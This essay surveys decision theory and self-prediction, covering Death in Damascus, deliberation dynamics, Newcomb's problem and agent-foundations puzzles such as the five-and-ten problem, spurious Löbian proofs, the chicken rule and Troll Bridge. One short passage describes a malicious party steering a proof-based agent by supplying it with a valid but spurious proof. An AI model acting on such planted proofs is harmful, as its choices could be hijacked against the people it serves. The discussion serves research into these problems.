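Hájek gives several cases in which it would be natural to assign a probability to one's own choice while deliberating. The diner can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to have either than to drink a glass of petrol. A woman may spend weeks choosing between jobs at two universities. If one dean then raises his offer by $10,000, she will probably think herself more likely to accept it, though she is still deciding. If the diner likes both wines equally and resolves to toss a fair coin, she should think herself 50% likely to have the red.

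He also imagines someone who studies a stranger's options, tastes and habits, forms a credence about what the stranger will choose, and then discovers that she is the stranger. It would be odd if her credence then vanished. Price suggests that such credences survive deliberation but are "muted" and no longer guide the decision. Hájek regards this as a retreat from the crowding-out thesis, because a muted credence is still a credence.

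Most of these cases show that an agent can sensibly have an act credence, not that she needs one to choose. Hájek also mentions a different kind of use, in models by the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius where deliberating consists largely of revising one's act credences. These models matter most when an agent's opinion about what she will do changes which act looks best.

### Death in Damascus

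Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example in 1978, in one of the papers that founded CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death, looking surprised, tells him that they have an appointment the next day. The man flees to Aleppo. Death finds him there and explains that seeing him in Damascus was a surprise because their appointment was in Aleppo. In the decision problem, Death works from a book, written weeks ago, that names a city based on a reliable prediction of where the man would be. The man dies if the book names the city he is in. Knowing all this, he must decide whether to stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo.

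Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that the two options need not be equally attractive, since travelling may have a cost. Suppose that survival is worth 10 to the man, that going to Aleppo costs him 1, and that the book is right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses. Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that the book names Aleppo is then

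0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If he stays, he survives when the book names Aleppo. If he goes, he survives when it names Damascus. CDT therefore assigns these values:

Staying: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

Going: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) − 1 = 8 − 8p

If he is sure he will stay, p is 0, and going is worth 8 while staying is worth 1. If he is sure he will go, p is 1, and staying is worth 9 while going is worth 0. Whichever act he expects to perform, the other looks much better. The two are equally good only when 1 + 8p = 8 − 8p, which gives p = 7/16 (about 0.44) and makes each worth 4.5.

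The strong thesis would leave the man with no value for p, so a causal decision theorist needs act credences here, or a substitute for them. A follower of EDT does not need them, because she uses the probability of survival given each act. That probability is 10% for both acts, so she stays in Damascus, which is worth 1, rather than going, which is worth 0 because of the fare.

The example also challenges Joyce's remark that an act's probability should not enter the calculation of any act's utility. Here that probability affects the value of both acts, though only through the man's opinion about the book. Joyce (2009) allows for this in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. He says that information about what you are likely to do is irrelevant in Newcomb's problem, but that you must take it into account wherever it bears on what your acts would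 cause.

### Deliberation dynamics

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Skyrms treats deliberation as a series of small steps. At each step, the agent evaluates her options using her current credences, then becomes somewhat more confident that she will take an option that looks good. He requires the steps to "seek the good", which means that she raises her credence only in acts that look better than the status quo. The status quo is the average value of her options, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to take each. Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012) apply this method to Death in Damascus.

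Joyce gives one such rule, in which the agent's new credence in an act is her old credence times the act's value, divided by the value of the status quo. Suppose the man begins 90% confident that he will go to Aleppo. Going is worth 0.8 and staying 8.2, so the status quo is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 1.54. His new credence in going is 0.9 × 0.8 / 1.54, or about 0.468. Repeating the calculation gives the following results.

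| Credence in going | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 8.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.468 | 4.74 | 4.26 |
| 0.441 | 4.53 | 4.47 |
| 0.438 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

After three steps his credence is very close to 7/16, an equilibrium at which neither act looks better and he has no reason to change it again. If he begins 90% confident that he will stay, he reaches the same point from the other side. This illustrates the Evidential Autonomy Thesis, because the evidence behind his first credence has no effect on where he ends up.

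He must start with some doubt about what he will do. Under this rule a credence of 0 remains 0 however good the act looks, so a man who was certain from the start that he would stay could never become more inclined to go. Levi's weak thesis, that an agent should treat each of her options as a serious possibility, therefore still applies in a model that is inconsistent with his strong thesis.

Convergence also depends on the size of the agent's revisions. Armendt explains that an agent who revises their credence continuously will settle at equilibrium, but one who revises it in separate steps may swing back and forth. If they become certain that they will perform an act whenever it looks better, they will change their mind forever. They can avoid this by making smaller revisions over time.

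Joyce gives two conditions for acting on one's present valuations, which explain why the man should not simply take whichever act looks best at the start. Full Information requires the valuations to incorporate all the available evidence about what one's acts would cause. Belief in Rationality requires them to be consistent with high confidence that one will do what is best. At p = 0.9, staying looks far better than going, but only because the man thinks he will probably go. If he expected to do what looks best, he would expect to stay, and staying would no longer look best. At p = 7/16, both conditions hold. The two acts are equally good, so he can be certain that he will choose rationally and still not know which he will choose. Levi had argued that a rational agent with credences about his own acts can never have an irrational option left. The man has none at this equilibrium, but he still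 has two rational options to choose between.

Armendt prefers what he calls "unadorned" causal decision theory. On his account, the theory evaluates acts by the agent's beliefs at a given time, and its verdict need not hold after those beliefs change. Both accounts allow the same reply to a critic who objects that the verdict from the beginning of deliberation looks foolish by the end.

### Ratifiability and Newcomb's problem

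A shorter test covers only the end of deliberation. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its best-known form in *The Logic of Decision*, called an act ratifiable if it is still the best act once you are sure you will do it. He added the idea to the book's second edition in 1983, hoping to show that a follower of EDT could take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Joyce uses a causal version, which applies CDT on the supposition that the agent has irrevocably chosen the act.

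Neither act in Death in Damascus passes. In Newcomb's problem, take a predictor who is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and let q be the agent's credence that she will one-box. Her probability that the opaque box is full is 0.01 + 0.98q, so CDT assigns these values:

One-boxing: $10,000 + $980,000q

Two-boxing: $11,000 + $980,000q

If she is sure she will one-box, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she is sure she will two-box, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

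Deliberation dynamics leads to the same act. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 at every value of q, so each step makes the agent less confident that she will one-box. With Joyce's rule the change is slow at first, from 0.5 to 0.4995 in the first step, because $1,000 is small compared with $500,000. Armendt notes that she eventually becomes highly confident that she will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty.

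Self-prediction therefore doesn't change what a causal decision theorist does in Newcomb's problem. It only lowers the amount she expects to win, from about $500,000 when she gave even odds to each choice to $11,000 by the end of her deliberation.

Jeffrey came to think that people in Newcomb's problem can't see themselves as making free choices, in which case we could learn nothing about rational choice from it. Joyce replied that Jeffrey had overlooked how closely an agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are tied to the causes of those acts. He argued that by adopting such a belief, she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and forecasts. He concluded that she does face a real decision, and that the problem is a counterexample to EDT after all. But if the predictor has already foreseen her new belief, it is hard to see why the correlation should weaken.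 People who adopted such a belief and then took both boxes would still have found the opaque box empty 99% of the time.

### Deliberation that ends without an act

The man in Damascus finishes deliberating with a credence of 7/16 that he will go to Aleppo, but he must either go there or stay in Damascus. Armendt and Joyce say that he should treat the choice as a tie and pick either city. Joyce thinks that any act with a positive credence at equilibrium is rationally permissible.

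But the options are no longer tied once the man chooses one. If he picks Aleppo and sets out, he becomes nearly certain that he is going, and then values staying at about 9 and going at about 0. Joyce accepts this, and says that the man will regret his choice whatever he does, and that a rule against choosing what one knows one will regret makes little sense when no act is ratifiable. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of irrationality, but the man still turns back, and CDT gives him no reason to stop reversing his choice unless he treats it as irrevocable.

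Harper suggested that he toss a coin. In the version without a travel cost, an even mixture of the two acts is ratifiable, although neither act is ratifiable on its own. A coin wouldn't help in a case Paul Weirich described in 1985, where Death finds and kills anyone who randomizes. Armendt adds that one should be careful about solving a decision problem by giving the agent a new option.

Arntzenius and David Wallace think that deliberation can end in a "mixed" decision without the agent tossing a coin. Plommer (2015) objects in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that this proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities in many of the relevant cases. He tentatively prefers Joyce's account, in which the agent ends with a mixed state of mind and then simply acts.

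A coin that Death can't foresee causes trouble for Joyce's account too. Suppose the man can toss one for a small fee and travel for free. The coin gives him an even chance of surviving, whereas only one in ten of those who choose for themselves survive, so it looks well worth the fee. But if his credence is evenly split between the two cities, he thinks he has a 50% chance of surviving in either without the coin, and he sees no reason to pay. In a 2017 blog post, *Dicing with death*, Schwarz notes that the man can't then resolve to stay in Damascus, since leaning towards it makes Aleppo look better. His only equilibrium appears to be exact indecision between the two cities, together with certainty that he won't toss the coin.

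The LessWrong wiki page *Death in Damascus* records a similar objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, put to Joyce. The man can pay $1, as part of the same decision, for a ticket that pays $11 if he survives. If he thinks he has an even chance of surviving, he values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it. But if Death is practically never wrong, he has wasted the dollar, and he could have predicted that. He would have refused the ticket if it had been offered after he had settled on a city.

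Both objections rest on the gap between what the man expects at equilibrium and what usually happens to people like him. With the travel cost and a 90% reliable book, he values each act at 4.5 at equilibrium, but people who stay get 1 on average and people who go get 0. A causal decision theorist will answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that he doesn't control the forecast. Act credences don't settle that dispute, and Sjölander reports that there is no consensus on Death in Damascus either.

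Schwarz objects to the method for a different reason, which is that reaching equilibrium leaves the agent worse off in some problems. Suppose that Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man if he ends up unsure what he will do. He has a 40% chance of living if he commits to either city, but none if he deliberates until he is undecided. He should therefore commit to one of the cities, although neither choice is ratifiable. Schwarz wants a decision theory to give instructions for building an ideal agent, and he thinks those instructions should cover such cases.

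The forum post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* argues that Joyce's theory is unstable in another way, because adding an intermediate step with no causal consequences would turn an agent who follows the theory into a follower of functional decision theory. Functional decision theory evaluates the output of a decision procedure wherever that procedure is running, including in a predictor's model. This sensitivity is a problem for Joyce's theory because a causal theory should not be affected by a step that has no causal consequences.

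### Whether an equilibrium credence is a prediction

If the man's credence of 7/16 is a prediction, it should be his estimate of how likely he is to go to Aleppo. Joyce says that act credences are predictions during deliberation, but that at equilibrium they are "no longer straight predictions" and instead measure how strongly the agent's motives pull her towards each act. The man will believe that people with his motives go to Aleppo seven times in sixteen, but he need not believe that he himself is 7/16 likely to go.

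Joyce compares this with Robert Aumann's view of games in which a player's best strategy is to mix two moves. According to Aumann, nobody has to randomize, and the probabilities in one player's mixture are the *other* player's degrees of belief about what she will do. Joyce admits an obvious problem with the comparison, which is that a person deciding alone has no other player.

The calculation may also not fit this reading. The figure of 7/16 comes from using p to work out what the book probably says, and the book is right 90% of the time about where people actually go. So p has to be the man's probability of going. If p measures only his motives, he needs a further assumption about how well the book tracks motives, and the equilibrium may be different. He could instead treat p as an unknown and solve for the value at which the acts are equally good, but a follower of Spohn could do that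 too, without believing anything about what he will do.

The choice between these readings matters in one of the purported counterexamples to CDT that Andy Egan published in 2007. In Joyce's version, you are deciding whether to shoot King Alfred. Killing him is worth 10, missing him is worth −10 and refraining is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them miss, and 70% of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of people without it. You begin 30% confident that you have the lesion, so shooting has an expected value of 4. But deciding to shoot is evidence that you have it. Shooting and refraining are equally good only when you are 50% confident that you have the lesion.

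How confident you end up being that you will shoot depends on how you revise your other beliefs as you deliberate. Joyce describes two methods. In "free" updating, you keep fixed how likely you are to have the lesion given each act, which is 75% if you shoot and 12.5% if you refrain. You reach equilibrium when you are 60% confident that you will shoot. In "constrained" updating, you keep fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot, and you reach equilibrium at 40%.

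Joyce concludes that a rational agent will lean towards refraining, but this conclusion depends on the constrained method, and he says he has no principled argument against the free one. If act credences are only a step towards the right probability for the lesion, the difference between the methods hardly matters, because both put that probability at 50% and permit either act. If act credences are predictions, the two methods' figures for them can't both be right.

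Attitudes to risk may also move the equilibrium. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon considers how risk aversion interacts with dynamic deliberation. At Joyce's equilibrium, shooting offers an even chance of 10 or −10, and refraining offers a certain 0. A risk-averse person would prefer to refrain at that point, so her equilibrium would lie at a lower credence in shooting.

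The constrained method is also hard to reconcile with the Evidential Autonomy Thesis. It requires your credence in shooting to stay between 10% and 70%, the rates for people without and with the lesion. You can't become certain that you will shoot while you keep those statistics fixed, however strongly you are inclined to do it. Joyce says that this suits someone who sees her actions as partly an effect of the lesion. But such a person isn't free to believe whatever she wants about what she will do.

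## The view that self-knowledge must be limited by design

Under Joyce's rule for revising act credences, a man who begins certain that he will stay in Damascus can never come to favour Aleppo. Few people are that certain about a choice they haven't made. But a program that can read its own code may be able to prove what it will do, and researchers have found that such a program can then make absurd choices. One response is to design the program so that it can't find out its choice too early.

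Much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and from LessWrong, a web forum where the institute's researchers and others discuss decision theory.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money, so it should obviously take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant, who cite a 2013 note by Benja Fallenstein for the problem, use it to show what can go wrong when an agent reasons about itself as part of the world. Such an agent may come to know which bill it will take, and it is then unclear how it should work out what would happen if it took the other.

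To evaluate the $10 bill, a follower of EDT needs this probability:

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, both numbers on the right are 0, and 0/0 is undefined. An agent that is certain it will take the $10 has the same undefined ratio for the $5, but it still gets the better bill. The agent that is certain of taking the $5 has nothing to compare the $5 with, so it has no reason to change its mind. Levi's weak thesis would rule out both certainties, but it gives no method for building a program that satisfies it.

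Giving up probabilities does not remove the difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider a deterministic program running in a deterministic world. Only one output is logically possible for it, so asking what would happen if it produced another means supposing something logically impossible. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. People seem to reason about some counterpossibles quite well. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. We can describe how internet encryption would fail if P = NP, and the description would still seem right after somebody proved that P ≠ NP. Standard logic doesn't support this kind of reasoning, because anything follows from a contradiction.

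### How a valid proof leads to the $5

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with two short programs, a universe U and an agent A. U pays out whatever bill A takes, and A looks for proofs about what taking each bill would bring.

```
Universe U:
  if A outputs 10, return 10
  if A outputs 5, return 5

Agent A:
  spend some time searching for a proof of any sentence of the form
     "if A outputs 5 then U returns x, and
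      if A outputs 10 then U returns y"
     (x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10)
  if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, output 5
  otherwise, output 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. One would expect it never to find such a proof.

The agent's code mentions A, so the program has to refer to itself. It can't do this by containing a complete copy of its own text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Programmers use a trick called quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Consider this instruction:

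Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Following the instruction produces the instruction itself. A program can do the same by storing part of its text as data and using that data twice, once as the text and once as the quotation. The program can then reason about its complete code, but it still has to prove what its output will be.

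The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which one can also state facts about programs and proofs. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns what such a system can prove about its own proofs. For any sentence P, if the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it proves P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

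□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because it sounds like something that a trustworthy system should be able to prove about every sentence. When P is "0 = 1", the statement amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. A system that proved this claim would also prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

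In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5 then U returns 5, and if A outputs 10 then U returns 0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. If A searches for long enough, it finds the proof. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so A outputs 5.
3. Since A outputs 5, U returns 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since A outputs 5, the statement "A outputs 10" is false. In standard logic, an "if … then" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false. The second half of P is therefore true as well.
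5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the code of A and U, so the formal system can carry them out. It proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. A finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an option is bad, which holds only because the proof itself leads the agent to reject that option. The agent has made no logical error, and P is true because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. Searching longer makes the outcome worse, because an agent that stopped early would have taken the $10 by default. The agent also doesn't learn from experience, because it never takes the $10 and so never sees the result.

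Someone else could also exploit the problem. The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside. If the proof is valid and concludes that some act is best, the agent performs that act. A malicious supplier can give the agent a spurious proof, and the agent will find nothing wrong with it.

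### What the agent has to know about its search

The program above is biased, because it outputs 5 when it finds a proof of the right kind and 10 when it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a fairer agent that looks for any proof about what the two bills would bring, then takes the bill that the proof shows to be better. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, since a very short proof shows that each bill is worth its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If U is a long, roundabout program that does the same thing, the shortest proof will be a spurious one that doesn't involve the complications.

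The fairer agent needs a particular kind of self-knowledge to go wrong. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that the argument has to get from "a proof exists" to "my search will find that proof". The agent must therefore know something about the order in which it searches. It must know, for instance, that it would come across a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $0" before any proof that gives the $10 a different value. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which developed from Dai's work and evaluates the possible outputs of an agent's algorithm by how the whole world would go if the algorithm produced them.)

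Benson-Tilsen works out exactly how the search order affects the choice, for agents that can tell whether any given sentence is provable. The choice depends only on each act's true payoff and the payoff that the agent checks first for that act. An agent that first checks whether the $5 bill brings $5 and whether the $10 bill brings $0 will take the $5. An agent that first checks whether each bill brings $10 will take the $10, even though it has the same information about the money and the same ability to prove things.

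### Doubt about the hardware

People often suggest that a real machine would avoid the division by zero because it can never be sure what it will do. Even if it knows its code perfectly, it can't know that its circuits will run the code correctly, so every act would have a probability above 0.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this often fails. First, an agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for that 95% of cases. Second, a probability can be well defined and still be useless for making a decision. They imagine an agent that is confident it will take the left path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go badly. So it expects disaster on the right and goes left. If this is *why* it always goes left, something is wrong with its reasoning, because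 it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

The same can happen with the two bills. Suppose an agent gives a probability of one in a million to taking the $10, only because it might malfunction, and thinks that a malfunctioning machine would lose the money. Its probability of ending up with nothing, given that it takes the $10, is 0.000001/0.000001, or 1. The agent therefore assigns the $10 bill a definite value of $0.

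People have similar thoughts and still choose well. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This is a strange prediction about what would follow from taking the $5, but it still makes the $5 look bad, so she takes the $10. A formal agent can have equally strange expectations about the $10 and be unable to discover that they are strange. Demski and Garrabrant think that when people make decisions, they must be doing something that nobody has yet described formally.

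### The chicken rule

A more drastic remedy is to make it impossible for the agent to prove that it won't take an act. Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule for this in 2011, and Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built it into a three-step agent:

1. If the formal system proves that you will not take some act, take that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff that the system proves you will get if you take the act.
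3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The step is usually known as the chicken rule. His agent finds out whether a sentence is provable by using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop running.

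The system can prove "if A takes the $10, U returns 10" just by examining the universe's code. If it also proved the spurious sentence "if A takes the $10, U returns 0", the two sentences would together imply that A does not take the $10. By the first step, A would then take the $10 at once, and the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove the spurious sentence, so the agent is left with the correct values and takes the $10.

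The agent never has to apply the rule. If it proved that it would avoid an act, the rule would make it take that act, so a system that proves only truths can't contain such a proof. The agent can't even prove that it will take the $10, because it could then prove that it won't take the $5, and would have to take the $5. It still makes the right choice. This is close to Levi's weak thesis in the form of a program, since the agent can't prove anything that rules out one of its options. Slepnev's agent also takes one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs the agent's own code.

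Benson-Tilsen shows that some agents have to do something of this kind. Among the proof-searching agents he studies, the only search order that guarantees the best act starts by checking whether each act provably yields the highest possible payoff. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If the system could prove that the agent won't take some act, it could also prove "if I take this act, I get the highest possible payoff", because anything follows from a false supposition. The agent would find that proof first and take the act, or another act for which it had found a similar proof, and the system would again have proved something false.

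Soares and Fallenstein point out that this optimistic search protects only an agent that is reasoning about itself and will act on the result. Suppose it evaluates the options of a different program, one that always outputs "low". The options high, medium and low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The search can prove that this program never outputs "medium", and so can prove that outputting "medium" would bring it 3. If the search checks medium before high, it selects medium.

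The halting oracle isn't essential. The forum post *A solution to spurious counterfactuals for functional decision theory* describes a version that examines proofs in order of length. If the shortest proof of what an act would bring has length n, any proof that the agent won't take the act must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken the act. The agent therefore can't assign the act a value by first proving that it won't take it. Other kinds of spurious proof remain possible if they are shorter. The post also jokingly offers a version for human beings, in which anyone who concludes while considering their options that they would *definitely* not do one of them must do it immediately. It advises readers to list acceptable options first.

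The rule is an odd way to make an agent act sensibly. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities, too. The obvious equivalent is to take any act whose probability is 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical claims, this version may only give the act an infinitesimal probability, which is above 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction.

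### Exploration that the agent cannot foresee

An agent that learns from experience can test its options. In epsilon-exploration, it acts at random with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise does what looks best. If it faces the five-and-ten problem often enough, it will sometimes take the $10 bill by chance, see that it is worth $10, and correct its estimate.

Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a separate kind of case and have no reason to apply what it learned from them to its ordinary choices. They suggest making exploration unpredictable by having the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do.

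That suggestion closely resembles the chicken rule. The forum post *Troll Bridge* presents four such rules, each a slight change from the one before.

| When the agent takes an act that it would otherwise avoid | What the rule is meant to achieve |
|---|---|
| It has proved that it won't take the act | No proof excludes an option |
| Its credence that it will take the act is 0 | Every conditional probability has a value |
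| Its credence that it will take the act is below epsilon | The agent has some experience of every option |
| At random, with probability epsilon | The same, using chance from outside the agent |

All four rules limit the agent's ability to predict itself, and the last two also supply it with evidence. But that evidence may be misleading, as Demski and Garrabrant show with a job interview. An agent that explores in this way applies to be a security guard, in a world where everyone else explores too. The interviewer wants someone too honest to steal even if they could get away with it, and is either an amazing judge of character or able to read the agent's code. If the agent steals as a random experiment, it may do very well, because the interviewer may have been unable to predict the theft or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. If stealing is the agent's normal practice, the interviewer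 will see that it is untrustworthy. Exploration therefore shows the agent only what happens when it steals unpredictably, although it needs to know the result of being the sort of agent that steals.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent plays many rounds, normally takes one box, and takes both boxes at random once in a thousand rounds. The predictor can't foresee the random rounds, so it forecasts one-boxing every time. The agent finds that one box brings $1,000,000 and two boxes bring $1,001,000. If it therefore switches to two-boxing, the predictor will forecast that instead, and the agent will normally get $1,000. When it occasionally takes one box at random, it will find that box empty. In both periods its records show that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. A causal decision theorist will say that the records are correct, and a one-boxer will say that learning from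 them has made the agent poorer. Random exploration isn't neutral between the two theories, because it breaks the link between the forecast and the act in exactly the rounds that the agent learns from.

LessWrong commenters noticed a related difficulty when one of them suggested adding a small random element to Slepnev's agent. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent, the suggestion works as intended only if the agent and the copy make the same random choices, which is unrealistic for separate machines. If they randomize independently, the result is something like CDT.

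### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule may also cause a problem of the kind it was supposed to prevent. *Troll Bridge*, which credits its main results to Sam Eisenstat, presents them as a story about an agent that wants to cross a bridge. The agent gets 10 if it crosses safely and 0 if it takes a worse route through the stream. A troll will blow up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason.

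In the probabilistic version, the agent follows EDT with a chicken rule. If its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses, and if its credence that it won't cross is 0, it doesn't. Otherwise it chooses the option with the higher expected value, and doesn't cross if they tie. It gives probability 1 to anything provable. The troll counts the chicken rule as the dumb reason for crossing. Since the agent's logic is sound, the rule is never triggered, and crossing would be safe.

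Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that Q is provable, and that I cross.
2. I am certain of whatever is provable, so if crossing has a conditional expected value at all, that value is −10. Staying off the bridge is worth 0.
3. I therefore can't have crossed because crossing looked better. I must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
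4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if Q is provable, Q is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it takes the stream. The size of the loss makes no difference. Even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would still give up a gain of 10 to avoid it. The probability the agent assigns to its logic being faulty doesn't matter either, however low, because the agent never weighs that risk.

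An earlier version uses an agent that acts only on proofs, and a troll that blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while arithmetic is inconsistent. That agent's refusal to cross is easier to defend, because it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. Its reasoning still looks wrong, because it concludes that the bridge *would* explode when it should be unsure.

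One commenter answers that the reasoning seems sane if we put it differently. To cross, the agent would have to prove that crossing is a good idea, and so prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply compares the agent to a chess player considering a move. She can't dismiss the move on the grounds that only a madwoman would play it, because she has to work out where it leads before she can tell whether it is mad. Otherwise she may avoid a good move only because she has always avoided it. This seems right to me as an account of chess, and it applies to the bridge too, because the only thing wrong with crossing is the agent's own argument against it.

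Random exploration doesn't help the agent, because the troll can count it as another dumb reason to cross. *Troll Bridge* also describes an agent based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to logical claims before proving them. This agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again. The post omits the detailed argument for this case, and commenters have questioned whether Löb's theorem applies to an agent that can find only finitely many proofs. A simple learner that doesn't reason logically will cross every time if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, though it may never learn to cross if it starts out pessimistic.

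*Troll Bridge* calls the result a catch-22. Without the chicken rule, an agent is open to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. With the rule, it can reason itself out of a safe and profitable act. In both cases the agent treats its act as evidence about itself, as the shooter in Egan's example treats shooting as evidence of a brain lesion. But the lesion does make people miss, whereas nothing is wrong with the agent at the bridge.

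### Whether the fault lies in the word "if"

Some critics on LessWrong think that the five-and-ten problem reveals a fault in one way of writing agents and has little to do with self-knowledge. They place the fault in step 4 of the proof, where "If A outputs 10 then U returns 0" is a material implication, which is true whenever its first part is false. People don't mean this when they wonder what would happen if they took the $10. On this view, researchers replaced the ordinary "if" with material implication so that they could use existing proof systems, and they should expect this to fail sometimes. The critics think almost any other design would avoid the problem.

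The objection explains the spurious proof well, but not the whole problem. EDT uses conditional probabilities instead of material implications, but it still can't assign a value to taking the $10 if the agent is certain that it will take the $5. One critic conceded that this makes the problem broader than he had thought, though he still regarded it as a weakness of particular systems.

One fix proposed on the forum is for the agent to reason about a modified copy of itself. To evaluate the $10, it imagines a copy whose output in this one decision is set to 10, and works out how much that copy would receive. The copy's output doesn't depend on a search for proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the agent correctly values the bills at $5 and $10.

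The proposal's example is a professor who wonders whether to slash the tyres of his own car. He is sensible, so if he slashed them, he must have had an excellent reason, which makes slashing them seem like a good idea. But he wants to know what would happen if he slashed them now, without such a reason. By fixing the act in advance, he can ignore what it would imply about his motives.

A commenter replied that this is basically CDT. A causal decision theorist also evaluates an act by cutting it off from its causes, setting it by hand and following its effects. The method handles the two bills easily, but it may fail on the problems that proof-searching agents were meant to solve. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If an agent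 changes its own act while holding fixed a probability p that the other program cooperates, it values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it defects. The other program does the same, and each gets 1. An agent that recognized that both outputs must be the same would compare 2 with 1 and cooperate.

Benson-Tilsen had already considered evaluating the universe with other programs in the agent's place, and agrees that this would give correct values in his examples. He keeps to proofs about the agent itself because he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognize their own copies. A designer could also mark every copy in the description of the problem and change them all together. But the copies may be written in a different programming language or otherwise disguised, and finding them is much of the work. A search for proofs does this automatically, because a proof about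 what follows from the agent's output takes account of every copy. The supporter of the modified-copy method also suggests requiring other agents to treat a fixed act and a freshly chosen one alike. This would restore cooperation in some cases, but it relies on an assumption about how all the other agents behave.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* objects that the causal method describes an inconsistent world. If you are going to defect, supposing that you cooperate means imagining the kind of person who defects right up to the moment of choice and then magically cooperates. It suggests erasing some information from the description of the problem instead. Once the description is complete enough to settle what the agent does, the only answer to "What should it do?" is the one act consistent with the description. Even knowing only that an agent maximizes utility is enough to determine what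 it will do, unless its options are tied.

This is a milder limit on self-knowledge than the chicken rule, because the agent can know its choice and leave that knowledge out when it compares its options. However, someone has to decide what to leave out. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent erases its act but keeps its beliefs about the contents of the box, two-boxing comes out $1,000 better. If it also erases those beliefs and keeps only the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing comes out better. Erasing information avoids the division by zero, but it does not settle the dispute between CDT and EDT.

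### What Demski and Garrabrant conclude

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem because it is hard to say what makes "if I took the $10, I would get $10" the right thing for the agent to believe, even though everything about the world in the problem is known and the agent only has to pick the larger sum. They don't expect future machines to lose money by working out their own choices in advance, and they say they are certainly not imagining AI systems written in formal logic that fail because they reason badly about alternatives.

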